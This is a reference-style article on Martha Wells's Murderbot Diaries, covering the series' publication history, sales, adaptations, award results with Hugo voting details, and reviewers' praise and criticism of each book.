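# Martha Wells's Murderbot Diaries: publication, awards and critical reception

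## How the series was written and published

*The Murderbot Diaries* is a science fiction series by the American author Martha Wells. Its eight books came out between May 2017 and May 2026. The narrator of all eight is a part-machine, part-organic security guard that has secretly freed itself from its owners' control and privately calls itself Murderbot.

Murderbot is a SecUnit, or security unit, a guard that corporations own and rent out. SecUnits are constructs, the books' word for manufactured beings with both machine and organic parts. Each has a governor module, a built-in device that punishes disobedience. Murderbot (its pronoun is "it") has secretly disabled its own, and uses its freedom mostly to watch serials while it goes on doing its job.

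In the Corporation Rim, the region of space that companies rule, constructs are property and indentured labour is legal. Murderbot's human friends come from Preservation, an independent, egalitarian society outside the Rim. Its closest nonhuman friend is the research ship *Perihelion*, a machine intelligence (Wells's term for a sentient artificial mind). Murderbot calls the ship ART, for Asshole Research Transport.

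In *All Systems Red*, the first book, Murderbot guards a Preservation survey team led by Dr. Mensah on an unsettled planet. Somebody has deleted information about dangerous animals from the team's data, and then the members of a neighbouring expedition are found murdered. To keep its clients alive, Murderbot has to let them find out that nobody controls it. The team survives the killers, who work for a company named GrayCris. Mensah buys Murderbot's contract and offers it a home in Preservation. Murderbot is grateful, but it does not want even kind people making its decisions, so it slips away on a cargo ship.

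### How the first book arose

Wells published her first novel, *The Element of Fire*, in 1993, and more than a dozen others, most of them fantasy, by 2017. *Martha Wells on writing an anxious, relatable killbot*, a 2021 interview with the journalist Andrew Liptak, contains her fullest account of the setbacks in between. HarperCollins took over the line that published her, supported it less than the previous owner had, and dropped her in the mid-2000s after poor sales. She found a new agent, Jennifer Jackson, for a fantasy novel called *The Cloud Roads*, but for two years no publisher wanted it. Wells was preparing to end her career when Night Shade Books bought the novel.

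*The Cloud Roads*, the first of the Books of the Raksura, came out in 2011. According to Longreads's summary of a 2024 *Wired* profile by Meghan Herbst, the novelist N. K. Jemisin admired the book, and her endorsement changed a good deal for Wells.

The idea for Murderbot came in 2016, while Wells was finishing the last Raksura book. It was for a sad short story about a SecUnit that must expose its own freedom to save the people it guards. She meant only to jot down the plot but wrote five pages, starting with a scene in which Mensah knocks on the door of Murderbot's cubicle. She returned to the story the day after she completed the Raksura draft, and she had a full draft of *All Systems Red* in under a month, even with a break for a back injury. *Announcing The Murderbot Diaries by Martha Wells* (Harris, 2016), posted by the publisher before the book went on sale, includes a statement in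 which Wells describes the five pages and the next-day start, so those details predate the series' success.

Wells told Liptak that she was angry and depressed that year and did not much want to be in the world she was living in. Streaming television was an easy escape, and she thought a being with a permanent connection to every programme would do little but watch. Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* trilogy, about a starship's mind confined to one human body, was an influence. Wells did hardly any research into real AI for the technical details. She had once worked as a programmer, and she drew on what she knew of databases, user interfaces and updates that break everything because they were released unfinished.

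The story grew into a novella, which the Hugo and Nebula Awards define as 17,500 to 40,000 words, and Wells thinks the length helped. A novella has little room for subplots, so the writer keeps to the main plot, but it has more room to digress than a short story of under 10,000 words. Busy readers are also more willing to try an unfamiliar author's novella than a 100,000-word novel. Tor.com Publishing, the imprint later renamed Tordotcom, was then in about the second year of its novella line. It had spent the first year building a mailing list and a reputation with books such as Kai Ashante Wilson's *The Sorcerer of the Wildeeps*. Wells attributes much of the rest of the book's success to luck. She says she does not know what *All Systems Red* would have been as a novel, so the comparison can't be tested, but the imprint had a ready audience for this kind of book, which her earlier publishers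 had lacked.

### The books, contract by contract

| Book | Published | Form | Unabridged audiobook |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All Systems Red* | 2 May 2017 | novella | 3 h 17 min |
| *Artificial Condition* | 8 May 2018 | novella | 3 h 21 min |
| *Rogue Protocol* | 7 August 2018 | novella | 3 h 46 min |
| *Exit Strategy* | 2 October 2018 | novella | 3 h 46 min |
| *Network Effect* | 5 May 2020 | novel | 12 h 47 min |
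| *Fugitive Telemetry* | 27 April 2021 | novella | 4 h 24 min |
| *System Collapse* | 14 November 2023 | novel | 6 h 36 min |
| *Platform Decay* | 5 May 2026 | novel | 5 h 45 min |

Nobody planned the Murderbot Diaries as a series of eight. Wells has said that she never plans a series, because for most of her career she could count on selling only the book she was working on. She finished *All Systems Red* as a single story, and the publisher then asked for a second. When Lee Harris, the acquiring editor, announced the purchase in October 2016, it already covered two books, so the request for a sequel did not depend on the first book's sales or prizes.

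In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot returns to the mining station where, as far as it can remember, it once went rogue and killed 57 people. It learns that malware from a rival mining operation had made all the station's SecUnits go berserk. On the way it befriends ART, which alters Murderbot's body so that it can pass for an augmented human. In Wells's first version, ART appeared only in a few paragraphs of backstory. She had to cut most of 10,000 to 15,000 words before she realized that she should show the two meeting.

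By then Wells knew the story was heading toward Murderbot's return to Mensah, and *Artificial Condition* had come nowhere near it. She asked Tordotcom whether it wanted two more novellas, and the publisher agreed. By September 2017, eight months before the second book went on sale, Tordotcom was advertising the third in *Murderbot is Back for a Third Adventure* (2017). In *Rogue Protocol*, Murderbot searches an abandoned GrayCris terraforming facility for evidence against the company and meets Miki, a bot whose humans treat it with affection, which Murderbot finds hard to watch. In *Exit Strategy*, which completes the arc, Murderbot rescues Mensah from captivity by GrayCris but suffers a near-fatal system failure in the process. It wakes on the way to Preservation with several offers of work. These later novellas took Wells about three months each, partly because Murderbot sees fights through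 drones and station systems as well as its own eyes.

In *Announcing the Title of Martha Wells' Murderbot Diaries Novel* (2019), the publisher said that it had commissioned the fifth book, a full-length novel. Wells recalled with amusement in 2026 that some readers, unaware of her backlist, had wondered whether she could write one. *Network Effect* took her 18 months, though she usually finishes a novel of that size in less than a year, and she again discarded long stretches. In the novel, raiders abduct Murderbot and Mensah's daughter Amena aboard a ship that proves to be ART, and the trail leads to a colony contaminated by alien remains. The book also introduces Three, another SecUnit that gains its freedom. The publisher's listing on NetGalley's *Network Effect* page and Black Gate's *Network Effect is the First Full Novel* (2020) both give the release date as 5 May 2020, though some references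 give 2 May. Black Gate lists the hardcover at 352 pages.

*Fugitive Telemetry*, published after *Network Effect*, is set in the months before it. In this murder mystery, Murderbot must investigate a stranger's death on Preservation Station alongside a security team that distrusts it, without hacking the station's systems.

The pandemic had meanwhile stopped Wells from writing for about six months. She could not make a new Murderbot story work, and in July 2020 she turned to a fantasy novel instead. On 26 April 2021, the day before *Fugitive Telemetry* went on sale, Templeton (2021) reported in *Tordotcom Publishing Acquires Six Martha Wells Books* that her next contract was the largest deal the imprint had yet made. Locus' *People & Publishing Roundup, June 2021* (2021) lists three Murderbot books and three others, beginning with the fantasy *Witch King*.

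The plan was to publish *Witch King* in autumn 2022 and a book a year after that, but *Witch King* came out in 2023 and *System Collapse* followed that November. That novel picks up directly after *Network Effect*, with the Barish-Estranza corporation trying to turn the surviving colonists into indentured labour. Murderbot is malfunctioning and has redacted the reason from its own narration; the reader eventually learns that it has been having something like panic attacks. At 256 pages, the book is much shorter than *Network Effect* and smaller in scale.

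*Platform Decay* has the same page count. Murderbot must extract three members of Mensah's family from an enormous ring-shaped station and ends up escorting other people's children as well, while a newly installed routine keeps interrupting it with questions about its feelings. Three, working separately, has been giving the code that disables governor modules to any SecUnit it can find. Wells told Byrd (2026), in *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What’s Next for Murderbot*, that she first imagined Three as a sidekick but changed her plan because Murderbot has little interest in activism and Three might have more. She also said that she now measures the series by Murderbot's mental health, and that only *Network Effect* really had an epic plot.

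The series also includes three short stories. "Compulsory", which *Wired* published in December 2018 and Wells later expanded, takes place before *All Systems Red*. "Home: Habitat, Range, Niche, Territory" (April 2021) follows Mensah after *Exit Strategy* as she copes with the effects of her captivity. "Rapport: Friendship, Solidarity, Communion, Empathy" (July 2025) is about the ship ART and its crew, and Murderbot does not appear directly. It is told from the viewpoint of Iris, who leads the ship's human team on a mission to a station in the middle of a hostile takeover. Fantasy Reviews' *Martha Wells’ Rapport Review* (2026) places the story just after *Artificial Condition*.

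### Sales and translations

Publishers rarely release full sales figures, and those available for Murderbot are incomplete. The audio edition of *All Systems Red* reached the *New York Times* audio fiction list in May 2018. The next three novellas entered the *USA Today* list at 95, 77 and 48, according to the catalogue description of *Network Effect* on Angus & Robertson's website. The same description gives a figure of a quarter of a million copies for the series up to 2020, but it is unclear whether these were sold or printed.

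*Network Effect* was the first book in the series to debut high on the bestseller lists. It entered the *New York Times* combined print and e-book list at 14 and the *USA Today* list at 21, according to Wells's agent (Jackson, 2020, *Network Effect by Martha Wells is a NYT and USA Today bestseller*). *Fugitive Telemetry* did better a year later, reaching 4 on the combined list, 14 in hardcover and 7 at *USA Today*, according to Reactor, the publisher's online magazine. *System Collapse* opened at 4 on the combined list and 12 in hardcover (Jackson, 2023, *System Collapse is a New York Times bestseller*). *Platform Decay* had the best hardcover debut of the four, at 8, but reached only 9 on the combined list (Jackson, 2026, *Platform Decay is a New York Times bestseller*). A book's chart position depends on what else came out that week, so these rankings show a dependable readership but not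 its size.

Publishers Weekly's *The On-Sale Calendar* (2026) lists a print run of 500,000 copies for *Platform Decay*, against 300,000 for Patricia Cornwell's *True Crime* on the same day. A print run doesn't measure sales, but this one is twice the figure the 2020 copy gave for the whole series, which suggests how far the publisher's expectations had risen.

The only total for translations covers all of Wells's work, which has been published in thirty languages, according to Macmillan Speakers' *Martha Wells* page. It is unclear how many of those languages have a Murderbot edition, but Japanese and Spanish editions existed by 2020, when both were nominated for awards in Japan and Spain.

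### Adaptations and the planned ending

In a February 2024 interview titled *Martha Wells*, Wells told the trade magazine Locus that an option for a Murderbot film had reached the contract stage around 2019 before the financing failed. She first exchanged emails with the brothers Paul and Chris Weitz in 2021 and later made a deal with them. Their series, *Murderbot*, began on Apple TV+ in 2025, with Alexander Skarsgård in the title role and Wells as a consulting producer. The first season adapts *All Systems Red*, and Apple renewed the series for a second season in July 2025.

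A graphic novel of the same book is in progress. Chiu-Tabet (2026), in *MURDERBOT DIARIES becoming a graphic novel*, reported in September that the publisher Cosmic Lighthouse would raise the money on Kickstarter. Erica Schultz is writing the adaptation and Gary Erskine is drawing it; Wells says she doesn't have the skill to write comics. An earlier graphic novel project had fallen through. Liptak (2026), in *Murderbot*, reports that the new project raised more than $152,000 within days, against a goal of $87,000. The book will include a new Murderbot short story and is scheduled to reach backers from November 2027.

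In the May 2026 interview with Byrd, Wells said that the next Murderbot book would "certainly be the last one for a while". She wants a break and perhaps something different. She did not say the book would end the series, but she said that Murderbot is now in a much better place than before and that this might be a good point to close the story, "if that's how it turns out".

*System Collapse* and *Platform Decay* are two of the three Murderbot titles in the 2021 deal, which leaves one. Wells had not started it in May because she was still writing *Hierarch*, the next book in the fantasy series that began with *Witch King*. She has long wanted to write a big story set on Preservation or elsewhere in its planetary system, and she hopes the ninth book will be that story, if she can come up with a good enough idea.

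## The awards won and the nominations declined

The Murderbot books have won four Hugo Awards, two Nebulas and five Locus Awards. Wells has also declined six Hugo and Nebula nominations, so voters chose the series more often than its wins alone show.

### Who votes

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, vote on the Hugo Awards. Each member can nominate up to five works per category, and members then rank the six finalists. The administrators drop the finalist with the fewest first-place votes, transfer each of its ballots to that voter's next choice, and repeat until one work has a majority. Locus' *2018 Hugo Voting Report* (2018) notes that most voters must like the winner, though it need not be their favourite. A few thousand committed fans vote, and in 2018 about 40% of eligible members took part.

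Nominations are counted differently, under a system Worldcon adopted in 2017 to limit the effect of bloc voting. LAcon V's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar and Astounding Awards* (2026), the official statistics of that year's Worldcon, describes the steps. Each member's ballot in a category carries one point, divided equally among the works on it. The administrators find the two works with the lowest point totals and eliminate whichever has fewer nominations. They then divide the points again among the remaining works and repeat the comparison until six are left. A fan who nominates three books by the same author therefore gives each of them at most a third of a point while all three remain.

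Professional members of SFWA, an association of science fiction and fantasy writers, vote on the Nebulas. Readers of Locus magazine rank titles in a poll for the Locus Awards, which have separate prizes for science fiction novels and fantasy novels. The Alex Awards are the only one of the four prizes from outside the science fiction world. The American Library Association gives them to adult books that appeal to teenagers.

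### Results by book

The years below are when the awards were presented. Nebula lists often use the year of publication instead, so *Network Effect* may appear elsewhere as a 2020 winner.

| Work | Won | Shortlisted or placed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All Systems Red* | Hugo, Nebula, Locus and Alex 2018; Ignotus (Spain) 2020 | Philip K. Dick 2018; Prometheus 2019 | |
| *Artificial Condition* | Hugo and Locus 2019 | Nebula 2019 | |
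| *Rogue Protocol* | | Locus 2019 (third) | Hugo 2019 |
| *Exit Strategy* | | British SF Association 2019 | Hugo 2019 |
| *Network Effect* | Hugo, Nebula and Locus 2021 | Dragon 2020; Seiun (Japan) 2022 | |
| The series | Hugo for Best Series 2021 | Seiun 2020 | |
| *Fugitive Telemetry* | Locus 2022 | | Nebula and Hugo 2022 |
| *System Collapse* | Locus 2024; Seiun 2025 | Dragon 2024 | Nebula and Hugo 2024 |
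| "Rapport" | | Hugo 2026 (tied fourth) | |

The Hugos honour work from the previous calendar year, so *Platform Decay* has its first chance at one in 2027.

Only three of the books were finalists for the Hugo, the Nebula and the Locus Award. *All Systems Red* and *Network Effect* won all three. *Artificial Condition* won the Hugo and the Locus, which fans vote on, but SFWA's writers shortlisted it for the Nebula and then chose another novella. This is the only clear case of fans and professionals disagreeing about Murderbot.

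Most of the smaller prizes also come from fan votes. Members of the Spanish science fiction association gave *All Systems Red* the Ignotus for best foreign short story, although the English original is a novella. Members of Japan's annual convention gave *System Collapse* the Seiun after passing over two earlier Murderbot nominees. In 2020 the French translations of the first four novellas won the Prix Bob Morane and reached the shortlist of the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, and the German edition was a finalist for the Kurd Laßwitz Award. The Prometheus nomination is the oddest, because Locus's awards database describes that prize as one for works on libertarian themes and the villains of *All Systems Red* work for a private company.

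### How large the Hugo wins were

None of the Hugo wins with published margins was close. In 2018 Worldcon received 1,813 nominating ballots and 2,828 final ballots. *All Systems Red* had the most nominations in its category and led every round of the final count. According to *The 2018 Hugo Awards in detail*, a digest of the official figures on the blog From the Heart of Europe, it won on the fifth count with 1,021 votes, against 554 for Seanan McGuire's *Down Among the Sticks and Bones* and 457 for Sarah Pinsker's "And Then There Were (N-One)". Wells had just over half of the 2,032 remaining votes, so the count could stop with three works left.

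*Artificial Condition* won a Hugo in 2019. The Hugo Awards' *2019 Hugo Awards* records 1,800 nominating ballots and 3,097 final ballots, the highest final turnout of the three years in which Murderbot books won.

Wells won two Hugo Awards in 2021, Best Novel for *Network Effect* and Best Series for The Murderbot Diaries. The Hugo Awards' *2021 Hugo Awards* reports 1,249 nominating ballots and 2,362 final ballots, including 2,040 for Best Novel and 1,872 for Best Series. *Network Effect* led in every round and beat Susanna Clarke's *Piranesi* by 1,139 votes to 707. The series won by a wider margin. From the Heart of Europe's *2021 Hugos in detail* gives it 977 votes in the last round, against 447 for McGuire's October Daye books and 381 for Mary Robinette Kowal's Lady Astronaut series. It had 44% of first preferences, the highest share in any category that year. Both the novel and the series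 were also well ahead at the nomination stage.

"Rapport" ended the run in 2026. The awards class it as a novelette, the length between a short story and a novella. It led that category's nominations with 64, according to LAcon V's figures, three more than Catherynne M. Valente's "When He Calls Your Name". Nine of the 64 nominators had entered it as a short story or a novella, and the administrators moved their nominations to the right category. On the final ballot it started fourth, with 283 first preferences out of 1,583 votes, and was eliminated in the fourth round with 328. H.H. Pak's "Never Eaten Vegetables" won. In the separate count for fourth place, "Rapport" and Cameron Reed's "The Girl That My Mother Is Leaving Me For" tied with 680 votes each.

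Until then, no Murderbot story had lost on a final Hugo ballot. Nearly four times as many people voted in the final round as in the nominating round, where 64 of 414 people nominated the story. When so few people nominate, a keen following can carry a story to the top of the list, but winning the final vote requires wider support.

### Why Best Series had to wait for a novel

A series is eligible for the Hugo for Best Series once it has at least three volumes and 240,000 words in total, with a new instalment in the previous calendar year. By the end of 2018, Murderbot had enough volumes but too few words. A novella has at most 40,000 words, so the four novellas totalled at most 160,000, and "Compulsory", the only other story then published, is far too short to make up the remaining 80,000.

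Administrators may place a story in a category if its length is within 20% of that category's limits, so a Hugo novella could in principle run to 48,000 words. Even four novellas of that length would total 192,000 words, well short of the minimum, so the series could not have qualified before *Network Effect*.

The audiobook lengths give a rough estimate of how far the series fell short of the 240,000-word minimum in 2019. The four novellas together run 14 hours 10 minutes and *Network Effect* runs 12 hours 47 minutes, so the novellas make up about 53% of the total. Together, the five books must have met that minimum, since the series competed in 2021. If the reading pace was about the same throughout, the novellas contributed at least 126,000 words, so the series was between 80,000 and 114,000 words short.

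Administrators enforce the rule. LAcon V's *2026 Hugo Administrators' Report* (2026) records that Nghi Vo's Singing Hills Cycle, another series of novellas, received enough nominations for the 2026 ballot but was excluded because it had not reached 240,000 words.

### The nominations Wells declined

Wells first declined Hugo nominations in 2019, when all three of her 2018 novellas, *Artificial Condition*, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy*, earned places on the ballot for Best Novella. She accepted the place for *Artificial Condition* and declined the other two. Accepting all three would have given her half the ballot. Earning three places was a considerable feat because, under the nomination count, each fan who listed all three books split a single point between them.

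When a nominee withdraws from the Hugos, the place goes to the work that the administrators eliminated last. Wells's decision therefore brought two more novellas onto the 2019 ballot. Four of the five rival finalists, all but Aliette de Bodard's *The Tea Master and the Detective*, came from Wells's own publisher, Tor.com Publishing, so at least one of the two added novellas did too.

In 2022 Wells declined Nebula and Hugo nominations for *Fugitive Telemetry*. She said she declined the Nebula nomination because the Murderbot Diaries had already won two Nebulas, one for a novella and one for a novel, and the place would do more good for another writer. Because of a three-way tie for sixth place, her withdrawal let two additional novellas onto the Nebula ballot. Her Hugo withdrawal opened one place.

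In 2024, Wells also declined Hugo and Nebula nominations in the novel category for *System Collapse*. Her fantasy novel *Witch King* was a finalist for both awards that year. The Hugos and the Nebulas each have a single prize for novels, so the two books would have competed against each other. The Locus Awards have separate prizes for science fiction and fantasy novels, and Wells won both.

When Wells declined a Nebula nomination in 2022, she said that somebody else could use the place more. That reason would also explain her refusals in 2019 and 2024. A wish to avoid competing with herself would explain those two years but not 2022, when *Fugitive Telemetry* was her only book in contention. The refusals don't establish a fixed policy, though, because she accepted the 2026 nomination for "Rapport", in a category she had never won.

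Other successful authors have also declined nominations. N. K. Jemisin's Broken Earth trilogy received the most nominations for Best Series in 2018, but she declined. Wells's Books of the Raksura was on the resulting ballot and finished fourth.

No Murderbot book after *Network Effect* won a Hugo or Nebula, because Wells withdrew both later books from those contests. Both stayed in the Locus poll and won, so the lack of Hugo and Nebula wins after 2021 isn't good evidence that enthusiasm faded. Nobody can tell whether the books would have won the other awards as well.

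### Four Hugos or five, three Locus Awards or five

Locus's database, updated in October 2026, lists four Hugo wins for Wells, all for Murderbot: *All Systems Red*, *Artificial Condition*, *Network Effect* and the series as a whole. It also lists six Locus Awards, five for Murderbot and one for *Witch King*. Some reference pages credit the series with five Hugos and three Locus Awards, but the records support neither figure.

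The figure of three Locus Awards is probably out of date. It was correct after the 2021 awards, before *Fugitive Telemetry* and *System Collapse* won theirs.

The fifth Hugo is harder to explain, because the books never had five. The most likely candidate is the television adaptation's 2026 award for Best Dramatic Presentation, Short Form. The episode "All Systems Red" won with 822 votes in the last round, against 391 for an episode of *Pluribus* and 309 for one of *Severance*. LAcon V lists the writers, Paul and Chris Weitz, and the director, Roseanne Liang, and names Wells as the author of the source book. Another *Murderbot* episode, "The Perimeter", came second. A third also had enough nominations, but the rules allow only two episodes of one show, and the showrunners withdrew it.

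The count of five Hugos and two Nebulas is also inconsistent, because it includes the show's Hugo but omits its Nebula. Gizmodo's *The Winners of the 61st Nebula Awards Are Here* reports that the show won the Ray Bradbury Nebula Award for Outstanding Dramatic Presentation in 2026. With both screen awards included, the totals should be five Hugos and three Nebulas. The books alone have won four Hugos, two Nebulas and five Locus Awards.

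## What reviewers praised and faulted

Even reviewers who love the Murderbot books tend to admit that the plots are simple. They disagree about whether the narrator makes up for this, and have disagreed more sharply since *Network Effect*.

### A simple story and a distinctive voice

Jason Sheehan (2019) called the story of *All Systems Red* "simple to the point of nonexistence" in his NPR review, *Sulky, cynical 'Murderbot' is one of sci-fi's most human characters*. But he loved the book. He had meant to read for five or ten minutes and couldn't put it down. He thought Wells had hidden a delicate, character-driven story inside a pulp adventure, and he put much of its appeal down to Murderbot's sarcasm, binge-watching and air of having seen everything before.

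Other early reviewers largely agreed. Andrew Liptak, in The Verge, found it a "pretty basic story" but fun, and admired the world-building. James Nicoll (2017), in *I'm Not Just One of Your Many Toys*, noted that the plot depends on corporate malevolence and thought only Murderbot's personality kept the setting from being unrelentingly grim.

Publishers Weekly's *All Systems Red* (2017) called the action "rousing but basically familiar" and explained what the narrator adds. Because Murderbot watches its clients through many interfaces at once, it can report events almost like an omniscient narrator while still speaking in the first person, and the humans never take over the story. NPR's *Murderbot Makes A Triumphant (And Cranky) Return In 'Network Effect'* (2020) praised how a machine narrator lets Wells slow down a fight that lasts fractions of a second until a human reader can follow it.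 The reviewer also found it funny and endearing that Murderbot files, backs up and tags its experiences, scolds itself for mistakes and cheers its own successes.

A few readers dislike the narration itself. A review of the first four novellas on Mike Pennisi's website, *The Murderbot Diaries*, objects to Murderbot's habit of putting parentheses inside parentheses, which reminded the reviewer of lazy technical writing at work, though the reviewer admits it happens fewer than five times in the four books. SciFi Bloggers' *All Systems Red: An Uneven First Book* makes a more serious complaint. The reviewer liked the ideas but would rather have heard about the book secondhand than read it, because it had too much technical jargon and far too many human characters for its length of under 200 pages.

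Liz Bourke reviewed the next two novellas favourably for Locus in *Liz Bourke Reviews Artificial Condition and Rogue Protocol by Martha Wells* (2018). She called *Artificial Condition* "perfectly paced" and praised the humour and pathos of the voice, but wrote that the "real joy" of both novellas was Murderbot's grumpy, reluctant interaction with other people. This matters for the later books because that humour depends on Murderbot having people to interact with.

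### Is it a formula?

Bourke's review also contains an early answer to the criticism that the books repeat themselves. To Bourke, *All Systems Red* felt like a planetary adventure, *Artificial Condition* like noir, and *Rogue Protocol* closer to a haunted-house story on a space station. Dana, who writes the newsletter *This Week in Books*, also saw a progression in the settings, with each of the first three adventures taking place somewhere larger and less human than the last while Murderbot keeps telling itself that it isn't bothered.

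Murderbot's job mostly stays the same, even though the setting changes. In Bourke's summary of *Rogue Protocol*, Murderbot is "once again" protecting soft humans who don't understand the danger. By the fourth book, *Exit Strategy*, the SciFi Bloggers reviewer had lost patience with the joke about a SecUnit that only wants to watch television. After hundreds of pages, Murderbot had learned that it sometimes likes being around some people and that it wants to live, which seemed to the reviewer like little progress. The reviewer found only half the books interesting, but kept looking forward to the next one and couldn't explain why.

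*Microworlds and All Systems Red*, an essay on the blog Super Doomed Planet, pairs the novella with the criticism of the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who accused science fiction fans of claiming great importance for the genre but insisting it was only entertainment when anyone criticized it seriously. The essay introduces *All Systems Red* as another example of "not grappling with themes". Bourke, by contrast, thought the next two novellas, for all their adventure, had "quite a lot to say about ethics, power, and personhood". Replying to the charge of familiarity, a Daily Kos contributor agreed that the science fiction devices are old but found Wells's deft use of them more interesting than their age.

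### Short books at high prices

Some reviewers objected more to the novellas' length and price than to the writing. The Frumious Consortium's *Artificial Condition* (2018) called the novellas "wildly entertaining" but not worth $9.99 each for about 150 pages. The reviewer, who borrowed the book from a library, suspected "a bit of a cynical ploy for dollars" and would have considered buying all four in one volume. The Wertzone's *Artificial Condition by Martha Wells* (2022) gave the same book three and a half stars, but found it more like the second half of a short novel than a story in its own right, and warned that each instalment cost as much as a full novel.

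That isn't literally true of the American hardcovers, which Locus listed at $16.99 for *Artificial Condition* and $26.99 for *Network Effect*. But *Network Effect* is nearly four times as long, going by the audiobooks, and cost only about 1.6 times as much, so readers who bought the novellas in hardcover did pay more than twice as much for the same amount of story.

The suspicion of a ploy is weaker, because Wells had not planned a series and so nobody cut up a finished novel. A reviewer writing as Metaphorosis on the book site Hardcover's page for *System Collapse* argues more convincingly that Wells and her publisher should have chosen a big book or a series of proper novels from the start, because the episodes are uneven and the main story is hard to follow across the gaps.

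### The test of a full novel

*Network Effect* let reviewers judge whether the series benefited from a novel's length, which could have made its sarcastic narrator tiring. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Artificial Condition* approved of the short books and doubted that a whole novel with this protagonist would be welcome. Nearly four years later, the same reviewer's *Review of Network Effect* said the novel had the intensity of the novellas and benefited from "more room to breathe". NPR's reviewer thought the kidnapping plot sounded "pretty basic" but that the book didn't drag.

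Russ Allbery was more enthusiastic in *Network Effect, by Martha Wells* (2020), giving the book nine out of ten and calling it the best so far. Allbery's main reason was that Wells had captured emotional avoidance exactly without making it irritating, even though Murderbot refuses to discuss its feelings for 350 pages. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (69)* credits the slow build-up, in which Murderbot comes close to feeling everything in the earlier books and finally does in this one.

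Locus ran two reviews together, *Liz Bourke & Adrienne Martini Review Network Effect by Martha Wells* (2020). Bourke, who admitted to being biased in favour of Murderbot, again found the pacing perfect. Bourke's favourite part may have been when Three, a second SecUnit newly free of its governor module, takes over the narration and discovers that it has no protocol for two friendly humans trying to reassure it. The humour there comes from a narrator much more earnest than Murderbot, so Wells's comedy doesn't depend entirely on one sarcastic voice.

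Martini had missed one or two of the novellas and was sometimes lost, but she thought the writing was good enough to make up for it. Publishers Weekly also liked the novel but noted that being captured had become "a matter of course" for this crew. Both remarks were mild in 2020, but reviewers of the next three books made them their main complaints.

### A detective story and a delayed sequel

*Fugitive Telemetry* followed *Network Effect*, the most admired book in the series. *Liz Bourke and Adrienne Martini Review Fugitive Telemetry by Martha Wells* (2021), also in Locus, described it as less substantial than its predecessor, which one of the two critics had read four times in a month. *Elementary, My Dear Murderbot* (2021), in the publisher's own magazine, promised dry wit, misanthropy and space adventure "in full". *Fugitive Telemetry by Martha Wells* (2022), at Happiness Is Free SF,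 gave the book three stars as a pleasant, lightweight read built on "a decent formula", in which Murderbot investigates a murder and solves it. The reviewer also noticed Murderbot becoming more assertive, "mostly through expletives".

A commenter on Reactor complained that hacking in the series is indistinguishable from magic, since it nearly always works and takes no preparation. Others replied that SecUnits are built to connect to security systems, and that Murderbot often just makes friends with them. *Fugitive Telemetry* deals with this weakness of the other plots. Murderbot has promised not to hack the station, so for much of the book it has to ask questions and look for clues like any other detective.

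Reviewers' most common problem with *System Collapse* was remembering who the characters were, three and a half years after *Network Effect*. The reviewer in a January 2024 *Book Review* on VM Brasseur's website only vaguely recalled the earlier novel, had great difficulty following this one and enjoyed it least of the series. The Metaphorosis reviewer also struggled for most of the book. In *System Collapse, by Martha Wells*, Allbery (2024) took other readers' advice to reread *Network Effect* first and found that an excellent idea.

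Reviewers had fewer objections to Murderbot's trauma. Publishers Weekly's review of *System Collapse* (2023) found the plot familiar and "somewhat unexciting", but thought Wells had "turned a corner" in showing Murderbot's human side. SciFi Fan Letter (2025) also found it interesting to watch Murderbot face its trauma while trying not to, but thought the exploration scenes dragged, more so on a second reading. Metaphorosis disagreed, writing that Murderbot "does similar things each time" with much the same sardonic attitude. These views are hard to reconcile, but a reader still learning who the characters are could easily miss a breakdown that Murderbot keeps out of its narration.

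### The split over *Platform Decay*

The trade press liked the eighth book. Booklist's *Book Review* (2026) gave it a starred review and called it "an incredibly satisfying ride". Publishers Weekly's *Platform Decay* (2026) found "no signs of slowing down".

Bloggers who had followed the series for years were much less sure. Mogsy (2026), in *Novella Review*, gave the book three stars out of five and wrote that "we've been down this road before", with Murderbot saving innocent people from yet another corporate disaster. Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* found it fun but with little that was new, and suggested that it could be filed under "Further Adventures of Murderbot". The Quill to Live's *Platform Decay* (2026) was the harshest review. Its reviewer, who had loved the first five books, gave this one 3.5 out of 10 and called it a bad filler episode and a list of events to check off.

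These three agree about the plot but disagree about the voice, which Mogsy thought as punchy as ever and The Quill to Live's reviewer thought "completely absent". It can't be completely absent, since Murderbot narrates the whole book and often complains. But the reviewer also said that Murderbot barely interacts with anyone, and he found glimpses of what he had loved on only about 20 pages in 250, including all of Murderbot's scenes with Three. T. O. Munro (2026), in *PLATFORM DECAY by Martha Wells*, had similar trouble at first. He gave up after the first fifth of the book, a long technical account of breaking into the station. When he came back to it after reading other things, he found that the story took off as soon as Murderbot met some humans, and he thoroughly enjoyed the rest.

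Bourke's 2018 remark explains much of the disagreement. The voice is at its best when somebody is making Murderbot uncomfortable, but *Platform Decay* opens with procedures. According to Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer, readers don't learn the mission's purpose until halfway through the third chapter.

The "emotion checks" from Murderbot's new mental-health routine also divided reviewers. Jim Abbiati, in Open Letters Review's *Platform Decay by Martha Wells*, expected readers to want more and more of them. Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer thought they mostly labelled remarks Murderbot would have made anyway. In Theory-Practice's *Platform Decay (2026) by Martha Wells*, the reviewer was tired of the book's whole style, counted more than 90 uses of "What the fuck", about one every third page, and complained of sermons on sexuality and family and of corporate villainy "rehearsed…again…and again".

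Abbiati enjoyed the book but conceded that nothing in it seems likely to kill Murderbot. The danger falls on Mensah's family, whom readers hardly know. Most long adventure series lose suspense in this way as their heroes become more competent. The blog review *Platform Decay (The Murderbot Diaries #8), by Martha Wells* objected to the action rather than the lack of danger. It argued that every mission in the early books was also a way for Murderbot to work out what freedom and friendship meant, and that the action has crowded this out since *Fugitive Telemetry*. It found more emotional weight in Mensah's one-word greeting, "SecUnit", than in whole stretches of the plot.

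The disappointed bloggers are probably not typical readers. Theory-Practice's page gives the book's Goodreads average as 4.40 out of 5 from 5,029 ratings. People who rate an eighth book have usually liked the first seven, so the figure shows that the series is keeping its followers, but it is weak evidence of whether the book is as good as the early ones.

### From page to screen

The 2025 television series had to leave out most of the narration that reviewers had praised. In *Review of Murderbot* (2026), written for a journal of science fiction scholarship, Jeremy Brett thought that Alexander Skarsgård compensated for this with his dry voiceover and tiny movements of the eyes and face, which reveal Murderbot's feelings and its efforts to hide them. Brett discloses that he is a friend of Wells and the archivist of her papers.

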